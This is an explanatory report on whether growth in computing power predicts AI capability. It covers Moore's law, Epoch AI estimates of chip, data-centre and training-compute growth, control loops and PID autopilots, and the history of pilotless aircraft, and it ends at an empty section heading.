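# Growth in Computing Power, the Spread of Automated Control, and What They Predict About AI

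## What is the argument from computing power to AI progress?

Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations that a machine, or a stock of machines, can do per second. People often use its growth to predict how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will be in a few years, partly because engineers can count calculations but nobody has a good way to measure intelligence. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation on decimal numbers. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Suleyman (2026) explains it with a room full of people at desk calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks nearly everything else in AI follows from how much computing power a company can get.

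The argument from computing power to AI has three steps:

1. Computing power doubles about every year.
2. As computers improve, they take over the control of more and more processes. Pilotless aircraft are the usual example.
3. The doubling will go on, so AI will soon be much more capable, and forecasters can say in advance roughly how capable.

Few authors set out the whole argument, but McGinnis (2010), a law professor, comes closest in *Accelerating AI*. He argued that computing grows exponentially, pointed to the American military's uncrewed aircraft as machines that depend on a lot of it, and concluded that AI with general human powers of thought is "quite plausible". His evidence on the aircraft was that the number of Predator drones in use rose from ten in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. This increase is good evidence that the military wanted Predators, but it doesn't show how much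 each one did without a person.

Other writers make only part of the argument. The *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* repeats a chess example from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992, and yearly doubling of computing power let a computer beat him five years later. An article for the Ripon Society, an American public-policy group, gives the most general version of the step about control, saying that more and more technologies enter the domain of computation and then share its exponential progress. In *Moths to the Flame*, Gregory Rawlins applies the idea to warplanes, with a slightly different mechanism. He argues that cheaper computers improve anti-aircraft weapons, which makes flying more demanding than a human body can stand, so the pilot has to be removed.

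### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that AI will be more capable in a few years than it is now. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, reported this as the common view in the field. He attributed progress to compute, data and better algorithms, and wrote that experts expected all three to keep improving for at least a few years. McGinnis holds the weak conclusion as a fallback, since he expects AI to become more useful even if it never matches human thought.

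The strong conclusion is that AI will reach a particular capability by a particular year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew it in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, part *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and wrote that this requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He compares OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, to a preschooler and its 2023 model, GPT-4, to a smart high-school student. He then adds up the growth over those years in compute, algorithmic efficiency, and "unhobbling", his term for giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step so that it can use abilities it already has. He expects about as much growth again in the four years after GPT-4, and therefore another jump in capability of the same size.

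The arithmetic is easy to check, but the relationship between compute and ability is much harder to verify. The forecast depends on each tenfold increase in compute adding about as much ability as the one before, and labels such as "preschooler" don't measure ability precisely enough to test that. Aschenbrenner grants that the comparison with children is highly imperfect. Suleyman shows less doubt, writing that once one looks at all the forces behind the growth of compute, the resulting capabilities "seem quite easy to predict".

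McGinnis expected computers to equal the hardware capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030, if the historical pace of growth held. Matching the brain's abilities would also require software. He treated that as a separate premise, with "daunting challenges" of its own, and gave no year for it.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If computing power doubles every year, it doubles ten times in a decade and grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If it doubles every two years, it doubles only five times and grows by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. A forecaster who mistakes one pace for the other will be wrong by a factor of 32 after a decade.

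Some authors state growth as a yearly factor, g, and others as a doubling time, T, in months. The conversion is

T = 12 / log₂(g), or the other way round, g = 2^(12/T).

Here log₂(g) is the number of doublings in a year. A quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, so its doubling time is six months. If there are only two readings, taken n years apart, the yearly factor g is (later reading / earlier reading)^(1/n).

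| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.41 | 24 months | 32 times |
| 1.59 | 18 months | about 100 times |
| 2 | 12 months | 1,024 times |
| 3.16 | 7.2 months | 100,000 times |
| 4 | 6 months | about 1 million times |

The factor of 3.16 is half an order of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and AI forecasters like to count in them because they can be added. Half an order a year for four years makes two orders, or a factor of 100. On a chart whose vertical axis rises tenfold at each mark, steady doubling makes a straight line, which is the kind of line Aschenbrenner has in mind. On an ordinary chart, the same growth curves upward. Kurzweil thinks even sophisticated people underestimate what is coming because a short stretch of that curve looks straight.

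Small differences in doubling time greatly change projections of computing power over long periods. McGinnis repeated a projection that computers would become a million times more powerful in thirty years. That requires about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months, which is the fast end of the range he gives for Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years). At the slow end, doubling every two years would make computers about 33,000 times more powerful over the same period. Doubling every year would make them about a billion times more powerful.

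At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil gave his favourite illustration, the project to read the human genome. After seven years the project had collected 1 percent, and critics said the rest would take centuries. Kurzweil answered that 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent (2⁷ is 128), and by his account the work finished seven years later. The example is useful for teaching, but the researchers could tell what 1 percent was because they had an estimate of the genome's length. Nobody knows the equivalent total for intelligence, so the computing capacity of the brain serves as a substitute in forecasts like the one McGinnis used.

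### Control loops

Computer control usually means a control loop, in which a system repeatedly senses its state, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat is a simple example. The University of Edinburgh's *Operation of the Control Loop* describes the steps for a water heater. The controller measures the water temperature and compares it with the desired one. It turns the heater on if the water is too cold or off if it is too hot, then repeats the cycle.

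Following this rule exactly wears out the switch, because the heater turns on and off every time the temperature drifts slightly past the target. Practical thermostats therefore leave a gap around the target, which *Thermostats*, a page from the engineers' association IEEE, calls a "dead band". With a target of 20 degrees and half a degree of slack either way, the heating comes on below 19.5 and goes off above 20.5. A boiler on a timer has no such feedback loop, so it burns for its set hour whether the house is cold or warm.

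An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a fixed height works like the thermostat, with an altimeter in place of the thermometer and the elevators on the tail in place of the heater. More elaborate machines run many control loops at once, some nested inside others. But an old mechanical thermostat can run a heating system unattended for years without a computer, so the fact that a machine runs unattended is weak evidence that it has much computing power, and even weaker evidence that it is intelligent.

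### Remotely piloted, automatic and autonomous aircraft

"Pilotless" means only that an aircraft is meant to fly without a pilot on board. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international aviation, uses the phrase "pilotless aircraft" in this sense. AviationHunt's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* explains that the phrase covers everything from free-flying weather balloons to complex aircraft with licensed pilots on the ground.

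An aircraft is remotely piloted when a human who is not on board flies it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, defines such an aircraft as one piloted from a "remote pilot station". Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, reprints this definition in *remotely piloted aircraft*. The Predator is the standard example. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, wrote that the uncrewed systems used in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars were generally remote-controlled, with limited automation for tasks such as take-off and landing.

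An automatic aircraft follows rules or a route that people set in advance, without a human acting at each step. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, is close to this. Scharre describes it as able to take off, land and fly from point to point by itself once people give it a task. A person supervises the flight and makes the mission decisions but doesn't steer the aircraft by hand.

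An autonomous aircraft chooses its own actions, in situations nobody specified beforehand, to reach a goal set by a human. The standards body ASTM International similarly requires that the system have the ability and authority to determine a new course of action without a predefined plan, in a definition reproduced in *Autonomous Operations Basics*. Clear examples are rare. The best candidate may be the X-62A, a converted F-16 fighter that AI software flew for more than 17 hours, according to a Lockheed Martin announcement relayed on the University of Georgia's *Flying on a Plane with No Pilot*. That figure comes from the manufacturer and doesn't measure how much the software decided for itself. The X-62A also has a two-seat cockpit, so software can fly a jet built for a crew, while a drone with nobody aboard may be flown entirely by a human.

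ICAO uses a different definition, which ANAC's *autonomous aircraft* gives as an uncrewed aircraft that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. Under this definition, a simple drone that flies a stored route with no radio link is autonomous, but a drone that chooses its own manoeuvres is not if a person can take over. The meaning of a claim that a country has "autonomous drones" therefore depends on which definition the writer used.

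Scharre suggests asking which tasks a machine does by itself instead of calling the whole machine autonomous. A self-driving car steers, but a person still picks the destination. He also distinguishes how intelligent a machine is from how much people hand over to it. A toaster and a land mine both work without human involvement once set, and both use very simple switches. In his view, better machine reasoning does not necessarily move more tasks from people to machines, which is a problem for using the spread of computer control as a measure of AI.

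### Training and inference

Training produces an AI model. A computer works through many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. In Henshall's illustration, a language model learns how likely "home" is to appear next to "run". Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, and the developer does most of them before the public uses the model.

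Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. One use takes a tiny fraction of the calculations that training took, but the total grows with every use. An aircraft that must act without a radio link has to carry the chips for inference.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument may use the wrong growth rate, or the growth rate of the wrong quantity. "Computing power" can mean the transistors on a chip, the calculations per second that a dollar buys, the world's whole stock of chips, or the total calculation behind one AI model. These can grow at different speeds. A company that buys ten times as many chips can do ten times the training in the same period without any chip getting faster, and Aschenbrenner himself attributes the rapid growth of training compute mainly to investment. A chip's headline speed can also mislead. Chips often sit idle, like the workers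 in Suleyman's calculator room waiting for their next numbers, because memory and data transfer lag behind them.

Computing power may also not be what causes automation. Two trends can rise together without being related, and uncrewed aircraft also needed sensors, radio links, software and a military willing to pay for them. In Rawlins's account, the weakness of the human body matters as much as the computer. The same doubt applies to AI, since Henshall lists data and algorithms beside compute, and McGinnis's argument assumes that software will succeed, which hardware cannot guarantee. Cases where computing power grew and automation did not follow, or where automation arrived with hardly any computing power, would help settle the question. The mechanical thermostat is a simple example of the second kind.

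Even if the rate is correct and the causal link is real, the trend may not last. OpenAI conceded in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of growth in training compute, that past trends cannot show how long a trend will continue or what will happen while it does, but added that it would be a mistake to feel confident that the growth would stop in the short term. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch, told Henshall that he expected developers to keep raising their spending until more compute improved performance only slightly, after which growth would slow to the rate that cheaper chips allowed. Aschenbrenner names a different limit, the supply of text on the internet. He wrote that progress would level off without a new method, however much money developers spent, though he expected researchers to find one.

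*On AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. If enormous increases in compute lay behind recent progress, then each increase produced less progress than people had assumed, and progress cannot keep its pace once the increases become unaffordable. Evidence that compute drove AI progress therefore makes it more important to know where the growth in compute came from, and how much of it came from higher spending.

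## Does computing power double every year?

The total computing power used for AI much more than doubles each year, but the computing power that a dollar buys takes longer than a year to double. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train the largest language models has doubled about every five months since 2020, and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled about every 21 months since 2023. Most of the difference comes from companies spending more, which the popular claim about yearly doubling leaves out.

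### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, published the best-known form of the claim in 1965. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* considered how many transistors and other components to put on one chip. Adding components divides the cost of making and packaging the chip among more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins it. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a certain number of components. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change for at least ten years. At that pace, the number on his chart would rise from about 64 in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975 (64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536).

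In 1975 Moore revised the rate in his paper *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. He traced the past growth to larger chips, smaller components and layouts that wasted less silicon. Designers had little wasted space left to recover, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

The eighteen-month figure, the fast end of McGinnis's range, is usually attributed to David House, Moore's colleague at Intel. House expected computer performance to double sooner than the transistor count because the transistors were also getting faster. So the claim that computing power doubles every year uses a rate that Moore gave for components on a chip and dropped after a decade.

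### The cost and energy of a calculation

Most users care more about what a calculation costs than about how many transistors perform it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated this cost in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares machines from different eras with each other and with people calculating by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard. Progress sped up sharply around the Second World War, well before the first integrated circuit, so Moore's law can't explain the early part of the trend.

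A more recent comparison by Epoch gives a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that Epoch found the cost of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions between 1940 and 2001. A factor of 100 billion over those 61 years means the cost halved about every 20 months, and a factor of a trillion would mean about every 18 months. The amount of computing a dollar could buy therefore grew by 50 to 60 percent a year, which is very fast compared with other technologies but well short of doubling.

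Energy efficiency improved at nearly the same pace. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that calculations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger later reported that the doubling time for computers running at full load had lengthened after about 2000, to a little over two and a half years. That slowdown reduces the efficiency gain over a decade from about 80-fold to about 14-fold.

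### Why single processors stopped getting much faster

Part of the reason for that slowdown is the end of Dennard scaling. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974 what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The power a switching transistor uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers make everything 1.4 times smaller. Capacitance falls by 1.4, V² falls by about 2, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power therefore halves. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip runs 1.4 times faster, has twice the transistors and gives off no more heat than before.

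This worked as long as engineers could keep lowering the voltage. A transistor never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows steeply as designers lower the voltage at which it switches on. By the mid-2000s the leakage wasted too much power for voltages to keep falling in step with size. If V stays the same in the formula, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area produces twice the heat.

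Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds down. Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, and its fastest desktop chips two decades later peaked at about 6 billion. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which speeds up only work that a program can split into parts and do at the same time. This suits AI well because training and running a neural network consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and thousands of small processors can share that work. The slowdown in single processors therefore held back ordinary software much more than AI.

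### Performance per dollar of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years, so even the fastest rate in that range is slower than yearly doubling.

For each quarter, Epoch adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid. It measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Without that adjustment, a chip maker could seem to double performance just by switching to shorter, less precise numbers.

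Growth was uneven over the three years. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the chip generation Nvidia began shipping in volume in late 2024. The line Epoch fits through all twelve quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent. The data cover too few chip generations to treat 49 percent as a constant rate.

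A longer comparison gives nearly the same pace. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch puts the gain in performance per dollar at about 37 times, which is one doubling every 21 months over nine years. Performance per chip doubled faster, about every 14 months, because buyers were also paying more for each chip.

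These figures come from specification sheets, and the performance users get depends on software, memory and the links between chips. Prices are also hard to compare. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for themselves, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's price includes its large profit margin. Google's v6e chip delivers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025, but an outside buyer would probably have had to pay more for it than Google did.

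### New sales and the installed stock

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly 6 times in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for Nvidia's H100 chip. It also estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 chips in the H100 line in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appear in the accounts.

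Sales are only the additions to the stock of chips, and the stock can grow at a different rate. Over a year, it grows by a factor of

1 + (chips added during the year / stock at the start of the year),

if one counts in computing power and ignores chips that wear out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times what it had been in 2024. A tripling means that companies added twice as much in that one year as the whole world had at the start of it.

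Suppose the world began 2025 with 1 unit of AI compute and ended it with 3. If annual sales then grow 2.5 times, from 2 units to 5, the stock reaches 8 units at the end of 2026, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock grows 2.6 times in 2027, and its annual growth slowly approaches 2.5 times. If companies instead bought as much in 2026 as in 2025, the stock would still grow by two-thirds. Growth in the stock therefore lags growth in sales, and a slowdown in the build-up would appear in sales first.

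All these estimates are for AI chips. They don't include phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so they don't measure how fast the world's total computing power is growing.

### Capacity for running AI agents

How fast the stock of computing power has grown also depends on the work it is used for. In a short analysis published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, Jason Li found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their raw compute had grown 2.6 times. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the error messages.

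The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Li compared all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their total peak speed on 8-bit numbers grew by a factor of 2.6, while the number of agent requests they could serve at once grew by a factor of 4.6 (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1). In the standard workload, the model has already processed 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each request and then handles about 1,000 new ones.

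The two numbers differ because memory often limits such a workload more than arithmetic does. To produce each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory, along with its stored results for the long text so far. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory spends much of its time waiting, and one with too little memory can't hold many requests at once. Blackwell chips added more and faster memory, faster links between chips, and support for shorter numbers, which take up less room. In Epoch's model, one GB300 can serve 8 times as many agent requests as an H200, a late chip of the previous generation, though its lead in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's peak AI compute and 73 percent of its capacity for running agents.

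The 4.6 figure is calculated from hardware specifications and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch checked its performance model against Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight AI model, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput. That is a large error in estimating the level of capacity. It matters less for estimating growth if the performance model overrates older chips by a similar amount, but a test on one AI model can't establish that.

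Epoch expects the growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year earlier, and the growth rate of the total stock tends to move towards that of new sales. The move to Blackwell also brought an unusually large gain. In Epoch's model, the next move, from the GB300 to a Rubin chip, brings a gain of about 2.2 times.

### The largest data centre

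The computing power of the most powerful data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Epoch AI measures each site by how many H100 chips would match its peak speed. On that scale, the record rose from about 80,000 in August 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio held it. By November, the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 1.5 million.

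Ten observations are not much to fit a trend to, and each is uncertain because Epoch estimates the capacity of most sites from satellite images, permits and public statements. When the researchers varied the data at random within plausible errors, the growth rate was between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year in 90 percent of the runs. The record also rises in jumps, and in June 2026 Epoch expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

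The record for the largest data centre can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if companies put more of their chips in one place. For AI this matters mainly because a large site makes a large training run easier. But a company may split one data centre among many jobs, or link several sites for a single job, so the largest model isn't necessarily trained in the largest data centre.

### Training compute

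The compute behind a single model depends on four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed in use × time.

Suppose 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, run at 35 percent of that peak for 90 days. They would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released by Musk's xAI in 2025.

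Developers can add chips and train for longer, so training compute can grow faster than any measure of hardware. For the leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute grows 10,000-fold in less than six years, while doubling every year would increase it only about 50-fold in the same time.

Estimates for other periods are slightly lower. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010 across a wider set of notable models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary and noted that the trend had held up since a 2022 study, which found about 4 times a year. All of these are slower than the doubling every 3.4 months that OpenAI estimated in 2018, but they agree with each other quite well, given that researchers often have to work from incomplete information.

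Training compute grows fivefold a year while the power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, partly because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry as a whole. Training runs have also got longer, though Epoch's *Data on AI Models* names larger numbers of chips as the most likely main cause of the growth in training compute since 2018.

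### How much of the growth is spending?

Epoch estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5 times a year. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, training compute should grow by

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times a year,

which is very close to the measured 5. Counted in orders of magnitude, spending contributes 0.54 a year and better value 0.17, for a total of 0.72 after rounding. Better value per dollar therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for the other three-quarters.

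The close match is partly luck. The 1.49 covers 2023 to 2025, the growth in training compute starts in 2020, and Epoch doesn't give a period for the 3.5. The intervals are also wide. If the rate is 36 percent a year instead of 49, better value explains a fifth of the growth, and if it is 66 percent, better value explains nearly 30 percent.

Another Epoch AI dataset, which covers more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, allows a check in which the periods do match. Epoch found that the performance of the leading supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year while their hardware cost doubled each year, so performance per dollar grew 1.25 times a year. That is again about a quarter of the growth on a log scale, which makes the one-quarter estimate more believable, at least as an average over several years.

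In any one year the split between higher spending and better performance per dollar can be very different. By Epoch's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips totaled about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. In 2024 spending tripled while performance per dollar rose 23 percent, so better value accounted for only about 15 percent of the growth in AI compute. In 2025 spending rose 63 percent and performance per dollar rose 91 percent, so better value accounted for more than half. Data from either year alone would give a misleading picture of how much chip design contributes to the growth.

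Compute spending by Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known developers, was still rising fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These amounts include the cost of running models for customers as well as training new ones, so they don't directly confirm the 3.5-fold growth in training costs.

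Garfinkel worries about what happens once the increases become unaffordable, and the split allows a rough estimate. If budgets stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year instead of 5, and its doubling time would lengthen from five months to 21.

### Which measures matter for AI

| What is counted | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
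| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components per chip, first version | 2 times | 12 months | up to 1965 | Moore |
| Components per chip, revised forecast | 1.41 times | 24 months | from about 1980 | Moore |
| Computing per dollar, all computers | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 18 to 20 months | 1940–2001 | Tom's Hardware |
| Calculations per kilowatt-hour | 1.56 times | 19 months | 1946–2009 | Koomey |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 21 months | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
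| Hardware cost and power needs of leading AI supercomputers | 2 times | 12 months | 2019–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI compute | 3 times | 7.6 months | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Largest AI data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6 times | 5.5 months | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Epoch AI |
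| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

The measures of what one chip, one dollar or one kilowatt-hour provides all take more than a year to double, except for Moore's first estimate. The totals for AI computing power, which people can raise by buying more hardware, all double in less than a year. Someone who assumes yearly doubling will therefore overestimate how fast the technology improves and underestimate how fast total AI computing power grows.

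Training compute is the most relevant measure for predicting how capable the next models will be, because it is the computation used to make them. Capacity for running agents matters more for how much work AI can do once a model exists, because it limits how many copies can run at once. Performance per dollar is better for predicting what happens if budgets level off and what a buyer with a fixed budget can expect.

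A machine that must carry its own computer, such as a drone, gains little from a record-breaking data centre unless it has a radio link to one. Its designers depend on how much calculation they can get from a small chip and limited power, and those are the slower trends.

Of the current figures in the table, only the hardware cost and electricity demand of the leading AI supercomputers double every year.

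## How did aircraft come to fly without a pilot on board?

Engineers learned to steady and steer aircraft automatically before digital computers existed. By 1914 an aircraft could keep its wings level without a pilot's hands on the controls, and in 1947 one crossed the Atlantic under automatic control. Engineers could not find an aircraft's exact position cheaply and reliably until the 1990s. In 2010 air forces still relied mostly on people to work out what an aircraft's cameras were showing and what to do about it.

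### Keeping the wings level

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 was unstable, so the pilot had to correct it constantly. NASA (2023), in a history of flight control, compares this to riding a bicycle, where the rider must sense and correct each lean. As flights grew longer, making these corrections became exhausting, and in the 1920s designers returned to aircraft that tended to right themselves, which were also easier to fit with an autopilot.

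The first autopilots used a pendulum or a gyroscope, which is a fast-spinning wheel, in place of the pilot's sense of balance. On 31 December 1913 Orville Wright flew seven circuits of a field near Dayton, Ohio, with his hands above his head, while pendulums worked the controls. But a pendulum swings outward in a turn and stops pointing straight down. A gyroscope keeps its direction while the aircraft tilts around it. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot in France in June 1914. When the aircraft tilted relative to the gyroscope, the mechanism moved the control surfaces to bring it back, which made a complete control loop without a computer.

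### How an autopilot holds altitude

To hold a height, an autopilot subtracts the measured height from the target height to get the error. It then calculates a correction from three terms:

correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error.

P, I and D are fixed numbers that engineers choose for each aircraft. The P term makes the correction larger the further the aircraft is from its target. The I term corrects small errors that persist, and the D term reduces the correction when the error is already shrinking fast.

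Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 980 metres and should be at 1,000. The autopilot takes a reading every two seconds, and its correction is an upward or downward acceleration. Let P be 0.1, D be 0.4 and I be zero for now. The first error is 20 metres, so the correction is 0.1 × 20 = 2 metres per second squared. After two seconds the aircraft is climbing at 4 metres per second. This simplified calculation treats it as moving at that speed for the whole two seconds, so it rises 8 metres to 988. The error is now 12 metres and shrinking by 4 metres a second, so the next correction is 0.1 × 12 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 metres per second squared, which slows the climb even though the aircraft is still too low.

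| Time (seconds) | Height (metres) | Error (metres) | Climb rate (metres per second) | Correction | Height with the P term alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 980.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | +2.00 | 980.0 |
| 2 | 988.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | −0.40 | 988.0 |
| 4 | 994.4 | 5.6 | 3.2 | −0.72 | 1,000.8 |
| 6 | 997.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.50 | 1,013.3 |
| 8 | 999.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 1,020.4 |
| 10 | 1,000.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 1,019.4 |

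With the P term alone, the aircraft reaches 1,000 metres while still climbing fast and overshoots by 20 metres. It then swings above and below the target indefinitely.

If a shift in the load adds a steady downward acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, the P and D terms alone would let the aircraft settle 2 metres too low, where 0.1 × error balances the push. Setting I to 0.005 corrects this. The accumulated error grows while the aircraft is low, until the I term supplies all of the 0.2 and the remaining error disappears.

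Each step takes three multiplications and five additions or subtractions. An autopilot that repeats these eight operations 50 times a second performs 400 a second, while a single H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵.

Feedback control doesn't need a digital computer. When Boeing's XB-47 jet bomber swung from side to side in tests in the late 1940s, engineers added a gyroscope that produced a voltage proportional to the rate of swing. That voltage drove a rod that damped the motion, doing in hardware what the derivative (D) term does in a PID controller.

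### Flying bombs and radio-controlled targets

Once an aircraft could fly straight and level by itself, it could carry explosives with nobody aboard. The US Navy paid for an early attempt, the Hewitt–Sperry Automatic Airplane, which first flew in 1917. Germany used the idea on a large scale in 1944 with the V-1 flying bomb. Gyroscopes and a compass kept the V-1 on course, and an air-pressure sensor held its height. A small propeller on the nose turned a counter as the bomb moved through the air, and at a preset count the controls put it into a dive. It often missed by miles, partly because the counter couldn't measure the wind.

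A human pilot on the ground steered radio-controlled target aircraft. From the 1930s, British gunners practised on the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled biplane, and American factories built thousands of smaller targets during the Second World War. These aircraft needed hardly any computing because the operator could see where they were going.

Germany's V-2 rocket carried an analog computer, which represents quantities as voltages and calculates by combining them in a circuit. The engineer Helmut Hoelzer built the electronic circuit, which combined signals from a guiding radio beam with measurements of the rocket's tilt.

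### The automatic Atlantic crossing of 1947

A US military C-54, a four-engined transport, took off from Stephenville in Newfoundland at 22:15 Greenwich time on 21 September 1947 and landed at Brize Norton in England twelve hours and five minutes later. *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948) reports that neither the pilot nor the navigator interfered with the automatic equipment. A 1948 article in the Air Force magazine *Flying Safety* also gives the flight time as twelve hours and five minutes, though TIME's *Science* put it at about ten hours.

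The aircraft had people on board. *Aircraft Flies Atlantic Without a Pilot* (1947), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, mentions an emergency crew of nine, while TIME reported 14 people. Both are probably right, since This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947* lists nine crew members and five observers.

The *Flying Safety* article, also reprinted by This Day in Aviation, explains how the controller worked. It raised the wheels at 50 feet and the flaps at 1,000, then set the engines for the climb. It held a preset compass heading until a counter reached a preset number of miles. After the last leg, the plane homed in on a radio station, lowered its wheels and flaps, and circled down to 2,000 feet. There it picked up a radio beam that marked the slope to the runway and followed it to the ground. Airliners didn't begin landing automatically with passengers until the 1960s.

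According to NASA's history, the flight program consisted of punched cards. In this report's terms the flight was automatic, because people had fixed the headings, the distances and the order of events in advance. As with the V-1, unexpected wind could make the counters inaccurate. A tailwind of 20 miles an hour would put an aircraft 240 miles off after twelve hours, so the C-54 needed radio stations to correct its course. Its pilot, Captain Thomas Wells, thought automatic flight was still "strictly in the Model 'T' stage".

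### Navigation over Vietnam

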